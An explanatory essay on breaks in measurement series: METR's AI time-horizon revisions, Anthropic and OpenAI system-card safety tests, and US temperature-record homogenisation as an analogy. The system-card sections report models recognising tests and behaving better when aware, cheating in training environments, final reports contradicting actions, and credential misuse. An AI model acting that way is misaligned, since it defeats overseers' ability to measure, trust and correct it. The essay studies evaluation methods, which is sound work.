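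Calculating the doubling time from only two models at a time shows the effect. From GPT-2, with a horizon of about 2 seconds, to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 189 days with the old value for Opus and 187 with the new one. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it is 172 days with the old value and 151 with the new one. The unchanged 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the long trend is robust, since nobody has tested the earliest models on the new tasks.

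METR cautions against reading the change as only noise, even though the 131 days lies within version 1.0's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. The interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two versions share most of theirs, so much of the error from the choice of tasks is common to both and cancels in the comparison. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It left 102 tasks unchanged, and these could serve as anchor items. Fitting both versions to them alone would show how much of the change came from the new and altered tasks.

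Some readers took the revision as news about AI itself. *METR time horizons now 10x year* said the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI was that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster". The post put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But most of that contrast already existed in the old version, where the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period and 109 days since 2024. Changing the starting year affected the estimate more than changing the instrument did. In August 2025, five months before version 1.1, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already estimated from the original series that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

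### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the analysis. Its software had used regularisation, in this case a penalty on steep curves. Analysts use such penalties to stop a fit from following random noise, but this one made every model's curve too shallow. Removing the penalty shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

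Alexander Barry (2026) explains the correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR. The penalty lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. This happens because the penalty reduces the slope *β*, say from 0.6 to 0.55, which flattens the curve. The flatter curve must still match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots around the middle of the task suite, say at one-hour tasks.

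- A strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, so its curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Flattening the curve moves the crossing further away, from 10.1 hours to 12.4.
- A weak model passes 30% of one-hour tasks, and its curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. Flattening moves that crossing from 14.6 minutes to 12.9.
- A model that passes exactly half of them has a horizon of one hour with either slope.

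The mistake therefore made growth look slightly faster than it was. It had little effect on the doubling time because horizons had grown so much. The horizon doubled about eight times from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and cutting the final horizon by 20% removes only a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by about 4%.

Barry then tested other choices METR could reasonably have made. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Few tasks were hard enough for it, so its result depended more on the shape of the curve. In one test, he changed the data so that Opus passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better than its real performance, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Real models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point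 to longer tasks.

Fitting other reasonable curves shortened recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%. A version of METR's curve with one slope shared by all models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

Restricting the analysis to private tasks made an even larger difference for Opus 4.6. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained a model on those tasks. Without them, most horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its advantage came mostly from four public machine learning tasks, on which it succeeded in 86–100% of runs, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also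 does well on other tasks of this kind. Barry concludes that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon, even without leakage.

Published intervals were already wide enough to cover most of these alternatives. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this width to the best models having nearly saturated the test. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

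### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's curve assumes that tasks become harder for AI at a constant rate each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible curve, *f*, that can only rise or stay level and is the same for all AI models:

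log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log of human time)

They also fitted a fuller model from item response theory, which comprises methods from school testing that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. This model accounts for the fact that related tasks are similarly hard and that repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. METR's basic model implies that about 60% of sets of repeated attempts should be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so extra attempts at a task add less information than they seem to.

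The estimated curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat part, tasks that take people 20 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 5. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's kind of curve did, by all 12 of their measures.

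Their revised horizons differ most from METR's for models of the GPT-4 generation, and some lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. When difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in a model's success rate can shift its horizon a lot. This may be one reason the GPT-4 horizons fell so sharply in version 1.1. Trends that start in 2023 are also less reliable, because their first points are the least stable. If the first GPT-4's horizon were 7 minutes instead of 3.5, the doubling time from that model to Claude Opus 4.5 would be 179 days instead of 151.

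Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. METR's series may therefore be a good record of AI ability on these tasks even where its values in minutes are doubtful.

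### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, METR had no valid timed result and used an expert's estimate. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of 4.

An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the trend. If every recorded time is half the true time, every horizon is half what it should be, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons moved much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large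 as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend does change if the error grows with task length. Suppose METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them faster than typical ones would. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. If the true time grows as the recorded time to the power 1.1, differences between horizons on the logarithmic scale are 10% larger than they appear, and a doubling time of 131 days is really 119. ErnestScribbler thinks this bias could change the doubling time, but he could not test for it without more data from METR.

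Random errors in the recorded task times have the opposite effect. They inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high by chance. Barry tried to estimate this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though he stresses that the uncertainty is very large. Horizons for models before Opus 4.5 changed little. If the estimate is right, part of the recent acceleration comes from errors in the longest task times.

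### The harder tasks of November 2026

Version 1.1 had few tasks that the strongest models could not do, and its successor, TH2, uses much harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

The new doubling time of about 110 days is close to the earlier versions' estimates for models since 2024 (109 days in version 1.0 and 89 in version 1.1). The two ends of the series also imply roughly the same rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and growth from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months.

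That rough check, however, assumes that an hour on the new tasks is equivalent to an hour on the old ones. This may not hold, since GPT-5's horizon changed by a factor of 1.55 in the previous revision. A shift of that size between version 1.1 and TH2 could put the real doubling time anywhere from 3.7 to 4.9 months. A trend fitted only to models that ran on the new tasks avoids this problem. A trend that combines values from both suites needs an overlap run, and only a narrow range of models is useful for one. Weak models fail nearly all of the very long tasks, and the version 1.1 values for the strongest models are unreliable. The best candidates are in between, such as Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours.

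Even a good overlap between 5 and 16 hours could not show that the scale stays the same for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the difficulty of those tasks might rise unusually slowly or quickly with the time humans take, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty flattened again around 20 or 30 hours, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon.

Reliable human times for such tasks are expensive to collect. Getting two people to complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Some of the human times for the longest tasks will therefore probably remain estimates.

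The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked. METR added more open-ended work, such as designing new AI evaluations for its researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than models from a year earlier. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

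### Which claims survived the revisions

The claim that horizons have grown roughly exponentially has held up best. It held with the new tasks, the new harness, the corrected analysis and both outside reanalyses, but it still depends on the original measurements for the years before 2023.

There is also good evidence that growth has been faster in recent years than over the whole period since 2019. The acceleration appeared in version 1.0 and became stronger in version 1.1, and the November doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the original seven. The regularisation mistake exaggerated recent growth by far too little to explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, for which it had little early data. The acceleration may therefore be limited to work with answers that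 are easy to check. Errors in the human times for the longest tasks could also explain some of it.

No single value for the recent doubling time is as well supported. Estimates range from 89 to 165 days, depending on the version and the starting year, and the post-2023 series begins with the GPT-4 models, whose horizons are the least certain. Estimates of the gain from one model to the next have even less support, as the two releases of GPT-4 showed.

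Horizons in hours have been the least stable, which matters to anyone who uses them to set thresholds or make forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at year's end was 24 hours, and by March she thought her forecasts had been much too low. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original figure, but it comes from different tasks. A safety rule for models with horizons of at least 8 hours would cover Claude Opus 4.6 at its published horizon of 12 hours, but not at the 7 hours 11 minutes it reached on private tasks.

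## Safety results across successive system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new AI model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. Recent cards from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are more than 200 pages long and cover harmful requests, honesty, dangerous capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). The developer runs most of the tests itself and uses the results to rank each new model against its predecessors.

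Anthropic published five such rankings between May and September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 rated that model above Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures and close to Mythos Preview, the company's best-aligned model at the time. In June, Anthropic (2026) described Mythos 5 as roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported a slight regression from Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best scores of any model so far.

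These verdicts rest largely on one test, the automated behavioural audit, which changed between cards, so they are not strictly a single series. METR printed its old and new time horizons side by side, which lets readers see how a revision changed the results. Anthropic's cards include much less of this kind of comparison.

### How the behavioural audit works

Anthropic runs the audit in four steps:

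1. People write most of the scenario descriptions by hand. Some describe attempts at misuse, some give the model an opportunity to misbehave on its own initiative, and others describe routine work.
2. An AI model, the investigator, turns each description into a live test. It plays the user, writes the standing instructions that the tested model receives, and either makes up the results of the model's actions or connects it to an isolated computer. It can also rewind and try again, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations.
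3. Another AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the tested model on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. The highest score is 10.
4. Anthropic averages each dimension over all the investigations.

The judge scores nearly every dimension in every investigation, relevant or not. In Anthropic's example, a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The average score on a dimension therefore depends on the share of scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave in that way. Suppose a model scores 4 in scenarios that could lead it to delete files and 1 in all the others. If Anthropic raises the share of those scenarios from 10% to 20% of the audit, the average rises from 1.3 to 1.6, although the model has not changed. For this reason, Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

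A new mix of scenarios can also reverse a comparison. Suppose lower scores are better, and model A scores 2 in misuse scenarios and 4 in computer tasks, while model B scores 3 and 2. In an audit with 80% misuse scenarios, A has the better average, 2.4 against 2.8. With 40% misuse scenarios, B has the better average, 2.4 against 3.2. Running both models on the new audit gives a fair comparison for the new mix, but the result still depends on what the developer chose to include.

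### What changed between May and September

| | Opus 4.8 card (May) | Mythos 5.1 card (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | about 1,300 | about 2,100 |
| Investigations per model | about 2,600 | about 4,100 |
| Investigators | Mythos Preview and a helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and a helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Measures of misuse and general misalignment | 13 | 20 |

A helpful-only model lacks the usual safeguards, which makes it better at playing a malicious user. Mythos 5 was the judge in September. Anthropic released it in June, so a different model probably judged Opus 4.8 in May.

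Some changes are easy to miss. In May, Anthropic described the audit as the same version it had used for Mythos Preview, but it had added 23 scenarios that began with real work sessions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, puts the Mythos Preview audit at about 1,150 scenarios, so the list seems to have grown by about 150. Anthropic also reworded some definitions. Sycophancy meant excessive praise or "validation of bad ideas" in May, and excessive praise, agreement or contrition in September. If the judge received the new wording, a model that apologises too much could score worse in September without behaving any differently.

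Comparisons within one card are much safer. In September, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations on each model it compared, including Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so the slight regression from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 was measured the same way for both models. Mythos 5 was the investigator, the judge and one of the tested models, but bias towards itself can't explain the ranking, since it ranked below both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In May, Anthropic also checked whether its two investigators agreed. They generally did, and changing investigators never turned a significant lead for one model into a significant lead for the other, though a lead could still have shrunk or disappeared.

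A single system card can contain more than one version of the audit. Anthropic ran a smaller version, with about 720 scenarios and no real computers, to test Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with their production safeguards on. Those safeguards sometimes pass a conversation from Fable 5.1 to an older model, so Fable 5.1's score there partly reflects the behavior of Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

The tests had changed again by the time of Opus 5.5. On 1 September, Anthropic listed very long tasks and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots. On 22 September, it announced that it had broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. If those scenarios went into the audit, the claim of the best scores "of any model to date" holds only for models that Anthropic reran on the broadened version.

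A model with the best audit average can still do worse than others on individual safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests in coding and computer tasks less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Following one model from card to card

A reader can detect a change in the test or grader by comparing a model's score in its own system card with its score on the same measure in a later card. If the developer tested the same version of the model both times, any difference beyond chance comes from such a change.

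Anthropic notes below its September tables on harmful requests that earlier models' results differ from those in previous system cards "due to routine evaluation updates". It does not list the updates, and the tables show only the new score for each earlier model.

One of these tables covers single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Its harmless response rate is the share of answers that did not help with the requested harm. Anthropic measures this rate through the API, which software developers use, and on its consumer service claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, reports the figures for Opus 4.8.

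| Model | Source of the score | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Its own card (May) | 97.98% | 99.17% |
| Mythos 5 | September card | 97.09% | not offered |
| Fable 5 | September card | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | September card | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | September card | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | Its own card (September) | 94.67% | 99.53% |

The check can't be done for Opus 4.8 because the September table omits it. The API rate fell by 3.3 percentage points from Opus 4.8 in May to Fable 5.1 in September. The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1, both measured in September, accounts for 2.4 of those points. The remaining 0.9 points combine any real difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 with the effect of the updates. Running Opus 4.8 on the September test would have separated the two. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 handled such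 requests about as well as earlier models, which is weak evidence that the September test was slightly harder.

On claude.ai, by contrast, Fable 5.1 scored 0.4 points higher than Opus 4.8. The results also differ by setup within the September card, where Fable 5.1 scored 1.7 points lower than Opus 5 through the API but 1.0 points higher on claude.ai. Whether Fable 5.1 appears to be an improvement or a decline therefore depends on whether the test includes the system prompt.

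The size of a measured regression also depends on the grading rule. Most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request itself and then give related practical details as part of advice on reducing harm. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many of these answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use. The regression might have been smaller under a more lenient rule.

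For some measures, even a complete set of scores would reveal little because the margins of error are wide. One test uses longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which an AI model plays the user. Through the API, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of these conversations, Fable 5 in 58% and Fable 5.1 in 60%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so the 4-point difference between them is probably due to chance. With these margins, a comparison between two cards could detect the effect of a change of test only if the change moved a model's score by about 20 points or more.

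In September, Anthropic replaced its whole test for influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts. The new test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. It includes less obvious requests, such as editing text or debugging code for a campaign, and it now counts partial help as harmful. Opus 5's July score came from the old test and can't serve as the baseline for later models, so Anthropic needed a new score for Opus 5 to report that Opus 5.5 had regressed from it.

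The audit scores are the hardest to follow because Anthropic publishes them as charts without a table of values. To compare them, a reader would need the numbers, with old and new scores side by side for each model that was retested, and the audit version that produced each score.

### Harder tests in place of saturated ones

OpenAI went further than routine updates when it replaced its saturated set of disallowed requests with more challenging prompts. The statistical reason is that harder prompts can make differences between models easier to detect. Suppose two models face 1,000 easy requests, and one fails 5 while the other fails 2. The difference is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be due to chance. On 1,000 harder requests, the same models might fail 200 and 100. That difference is 10 points with a standard error of 1.6, which is too large to attribute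 to chance.

An overlap run, the usual remedy for a break in a series, does not help much here. If every model scores about 99% on the old set, those scores are almost useless for predicting results on the new one. A model that scores 99.5% on the easy requests might score 70% or 90% on the hard ones. The old series therefore has to end at the switch unless someone runs the earlier models on the harder prompts.

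The newer test now has its own series of results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September 2026 has a section titled "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts", and so does *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update OpenAI published five weeks later. But the shared title does not guarantee that the test is the same. To join the two sets of results, a reader needs one model's score in both documents and a statement of whether the prompts, the policy and the grader stayed the same. Other parts of the document did change in those five weeks; for example, OpenAI added a test called MentalHealthBench.

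Anthropic has faced the same problem. Its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards. Harder tests can also saturate quickly. In July, Anthropic used an updated test of whether a model could run a covert influence campaign, and a helpful-only Opus 5 scored well below the level needed to run one on its own. By September, a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

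### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on how often this happens. If *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises:

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 60% of all the tests, its measured rate is 5.2%. A successor with the same two rates that recognises 90% would have a measured rate of 2.8%, a false improvement on an unchanged test. If the developer then makes the test more realistic, and the older model recognises only 30% of the scenarios, its measured rate rises to 7.6% although the model is the same.

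Experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 give some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, then ran the audit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, quotes the finding that cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts rose modestly, while other evaluations changed little. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that awareness was not yet distorting the results much. The experiments are an imperfect test of awareness's effect, because suppressing part of a model's internal activity could change its behaviour in other ways.

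Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the alternative of changing the test rather than the models. Petri is an open-source tool that works much like the behavioural audit. Anthropic wanted to remove avoidable clues, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obvious traps. It kept the clues a scenario needs, such as unusual authority or access to secret information.

Version 2.0 makes its tests more realistic in two ways. A classifier, an AI model instructed to spot anything unrealistic, checks each of the investigator's moves and sends back any that need rewriting before the tested model sees them. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that suggested nobody was watching, and making the opportunities to misbehave subtler and later in the conversation.

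Anthropic then ran Petri on ten models with these changes applied separately and together, using two investigators and three judges. Among Claude models, the rewritten scenarios reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures include only cases where the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

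Misbehaviour did not rise as predicted. Most models misbehaved at about the same rate as before, and several took less unprompted initiative (drastic actions that nobody had asked for). Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the opportunities were now so inconspicuous that some models missed or ignored them. A more realistic test can therefore also make a model look safer, so testers can't assume which way scores will move. The stable rates might mean that awareness had little influence on these models, but unspoken awareness or missed opportunities could also have hidden an effect.

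Anthropic ran the same models with and without each change, so it could see the effect of the realism changes directly. Petri 2.0 also added 70 scenarios, bringing the total to 181. The comparison did not cover the new scenarios, so scores from Petri's first version still can't be compared directly with scores from version 2.0.

Awareness of being tested also changes from one model to the next. In the Petri results, Gemini 3 Pro said that it was in a test more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though much less often than recent Claude models. Anthropic's audit measures stated awareness separately, and in September Mythos 5.1 was in line with earlier models. This makes it less likely that growing awareness created a false improvement in that comparison, but it doesn't rule that out, because Anthropic had found in June that Mythos 5 did not always say when it suspected a test.

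### Outside reviews and the case for changing the tests

Outside reviews of the cards give little evidence on whether the trends are real. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* credits Anthropic with testing difficult conversations as well as easy requests, and accepts the published improvement over Opus 4.7 on those conversations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the biology results keep rising modestly and asks how high they would have to go to trigger the next threshold. Without an answer, readers can't judge whether a change of test matters to the threshold decision.

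METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but only for its effect on AI research and not for its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Anthropic also has one of its own models review each alignment assessment. The September review, by Mythos 5, found that the list of the audit's blind spots left out some that Anthropic knew about, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

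Developers argue for changing the tests partly because each system card is meant to support a decision about releasing a particular model. Anthropic argues that its assessments must evolve because the risks change as models become more capable. It added scenarios about escaping from test environments because newer models might be able to escape and cause harm outside, and an audit unchanged since May would have provided less information about that risk.

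Old tests can also stop working as intended when models improve. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left room for it. Its checks had missed this partly because they relied on older models, which could not find the loopholes that a stronger model could exploit in the same environments.

In the same card, Anthropic shows that a developer can keep a fixed set of tasks alongside new ones. It used automated classifiers to search the training records of every model released since Opus 4.6 for dishonesty and cheating, with the same judge model for all of them. In environments that the earliest models had also used, Opus 4.6's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.59% of episodes, compared with 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. This is better evidence of a real decline than comparing audit scores from different cards,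 although the models trained on different mixes of tasks overall.

Credential misuse, meaning that a model looks for or uses passwords and keys it should not have, shows why the fixed set is not enough. On the fixed environments, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and the classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%. A chart of the fixed set alone would show no credential misuse by Mythos 5.1, while one that joined the earlier models' fixed-set rates to the 0.43% would show at least a fortyfold increase, most of which could come from the new environments.

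## Weather stations and the correction of temperature records

Climate scientists cannot remeasure the temperature of 1930 with a modern thermometer, so they have to estimate from the surviving readings how much each change of instrument shifted the record. The best-studied case is the US Historical Climatology Network, a set of 1,218 stations whose records the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses to track American temperatures back to 1895. Menne, Williams and Vose (2009), in *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2*, found about one significant artificial shift for every 15 to 20 years of a station's record. About half of these shifts were missing from the station archives. Climatologists call the work of finding and removing such shifts homogenisation.

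### How American stations changed

Volunteers run most of the stations. Before the 1940s, most of them read their thermometers near sunset, as the Weather Bureau instructed. They gradually switched to morning readings, which suited river and flood forecasting. In the 1980s, electronic sensors replaced liquid-in-glass thermometers at most sites, and about 5% of the network later converted to fully automated stations. Many stations also moved, some several times.

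| Change | Period | Effect on daily highs | Effect on daily lows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon to morning readings | gradual, mostly since 1950 | lower | lower |
| Liquid thermometer to electronic sensor | mostly mid- and late 1980s | −0.52°C | +0.37°C |
| Conversion to automated station | after 1992 | −0.44°C | −0.45°C |
| Relocation | throughout | up or down | up or down, often larger than for highs |

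Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, estimated that the new reading times lowered recorded temperatures by about 0.25°C on average. The figures for electronic sensors are averages over only the stations where the change made a significant difference, about 40% of some 850 conversions. The first version of the dataset applied one average correction to every converted station, and Menne and colleagues concluded that this correction was too large for the network as a whole.

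The time of the reading has the least obvious effect. A traditional station has thermometers that hold the highest and lowest temperatures since the observer last reset them. Suppose the observer reads and resets them at 5 p.m. every day. If it is still 35°C at 5 p.m. on a hot Tuesday, the thermometer starts its next 24 hours at 35°C. The observer then records a high of 35°C on Wednesday, even though Wednesday reaches only 28°C. Counting the hot afternoon twice raises the average high for a 30-day month by 7/30, or 0.23°C.

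With morning readings, cold nights count twice instead. If it is 3°C when the observer resets the thermometer at 7 a.m. and the next night is mild, with a low of 9°C, the recorded low is still 3°C, which lowers the month's average low by 0.2°C. Keeping to either reading time doesn't distort the trend, but switching from afternoon to morning does, because it replaces a warm error with a cold one.

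NOAA corrects for reading times separately, using the documented observation schedule and a statistical model built from hourly data at 79 stations. A later check against hourly data from 500 other station records, covering 1965 to 2001, confirmed that the model predicts the bias well.

### Finding a break by comparing neighbours

For all other changes NOAA uses an algorithm that Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, designed to work even when nobody recorded the change. It relies on the fact that nearby stations have nearly the same weather. If X and Y are two such stations, then for each month:

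X − Y = (difference in climate) + (shift at X − shift at Y) + noise

The difference in climate between two stations in the same region stays roughly constant, so a lasting jump in the difference between their records points to a change at one of them. Suppose a region warms by 0.3°C while station A moves to a site that is 1°C cooler. A's record falls by 0.7°C, which might be mistaken for real cooling. But A falls by 1°C relative to both stations B and C, while the difference between B and C stays the same, so the break must be at A.

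The algorithm does this for thousands of stations at once:

1. For each station it takes the 100 nearest others and selects about 40 whose month-to-month changes match the station's best. It tries to have at least seven with data at any time. It then calculates the difference series for every pair.
2. In each difference series it looks for the date at which the averages before and after differ most. If the difference is statistically significant, it splits the series there and searches each part again. It also checks whether a gradual trend would fit better than a sudden step.
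3. It provisionally assigns each break to both stations in the pair and counts how often each station comes up for each date. The station with the highest count is taken as the source, its neighbours' counts for that date go down, and the process repeats.
4. It matches the break to a documented event if one falls close enough in time. It then estimates the size of the shift from several neighbours that had no breaks for two years on either side, and takes the median. If the estimates are too scattered to rule out zero, it makes no adjustment.

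The adjustment brings all earlier values into line with the station's current setup. For Chula Vista, California, the algorithm found two significant breaks in the daily highs that matched documented station moves in 1982 and 1985.

Older methods compared each station with the average of its neighbours. Breaks in the neighbours' records carry over into that average and then look like breaks at the station being examined. Menne and Williams simulated stations that had no breaks but whose five neighbours had two each. The pairwise algorithm correctly found no breaks at 95% of these stations, while the older method wrongly found breaks at all of them.

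Gradual changes are harder to correct than sudden ones. A tree may grow beside a station for decades until someone cuts it down. If an analyst removes only the jump caused by the felling, the slow drift before it remains and becomes a false long-term trend. At Cheesman in Colorado, the record sometimes drifted by more than 4°C in five years relative to neighbouring stations before jumping back, and removing just the jumps gave an absurd result. Menne and Williams therefore size every adjustment by the difference between the average temperatures before and after the break, which removes most of the drift along with the jump. This method also largely removes genuine local changes, such as the warming of a growing city.

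Correcting only the documented changes can also bias a record, as it did in the first version of the dataset. For daily lows, the documented shifts were more often downward and the undocumented ones more often upward, so removing only the documented ones added false warming. A separate correction for city growth removed some of it, but the first version still had daily lows rising by 0.090°C per decade, compared with 0.075°C in the second. A safety series could be biased in the same way if a developer adjusted for its announced test changes but not for routine updates.

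### When every station changes at once

The method assumes that neighbours share the climate but not the break. Suppose stations A, B and C all receive new sensors on the same day, and the sensors read 0.5°C too low. All three records fall by 0.5°C, so the differences between them stay the same and the algorithm detects no break. Menne and Williams acknowledge that comparison with neighbours does not work in this case.

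The American network avoided the problem partly by luck. About two thirds of the stations in the wider network switched to electronic sensors in the mid- and late 1980s, but on different dates, so many still had neighbours using the old instruments when they switched.

Changes to AI safety tests usually resemble the case in which the method fails. A developer that adopts a new judge normally uses it for every model from then on, which leaves no unchanged series for comparison. Nothing makes successive AI models improve together the way a shared climate makes nearby towns warm together. Rerunning an old model with the new judge gives a better comparison than neighbouring stations do. A developer could also introduce the new judge on some categories of tasks before others. That would recreate the American situation, but it would work only if failure rates across the categories normally rise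 and fall together.

### Tests with inserted breaks

Nobody knows the true temperature history of the United States, so researchers test the algorithms on artificial records into which they have inserted breaks. In their own simulations, Menne and Williams gave each 100-year series about five breaks. The algorithm found 67% of them, and about 7% of its detections were false. Most of the breaks it missed were small, and its corrections reduced the typical error in the long-term trend by 84%. When the series also contained gradual drifts, 20% of the detections were false.

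Developers who design their own test may unintentionally favour their own method. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012) divided the work to prevent this in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*. Thorne took temperatures from climate models, sampled them at the locations of about 7,200 American stations, and added breaks to make eight artificial histories. Williams and Menne, who had developed the algorithm, ran the standard version and 100 variants before learning what he had added. For the variants, they randomly changed 17 settings that had required a judgement call, such as the number of neighbours or the threshold for significance.

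One of the histories had no breaks, and no variant of the algorithm shifted its national trend appreciably. In four others, the breaks added false warming, the opposite of what the researchers suspected in the real data, so these histories could be used to check whether the algorithm simply tends to produce warming. Every variant reduced the false warming, and in at least one of these histories the standard version removed more than 95% of it.

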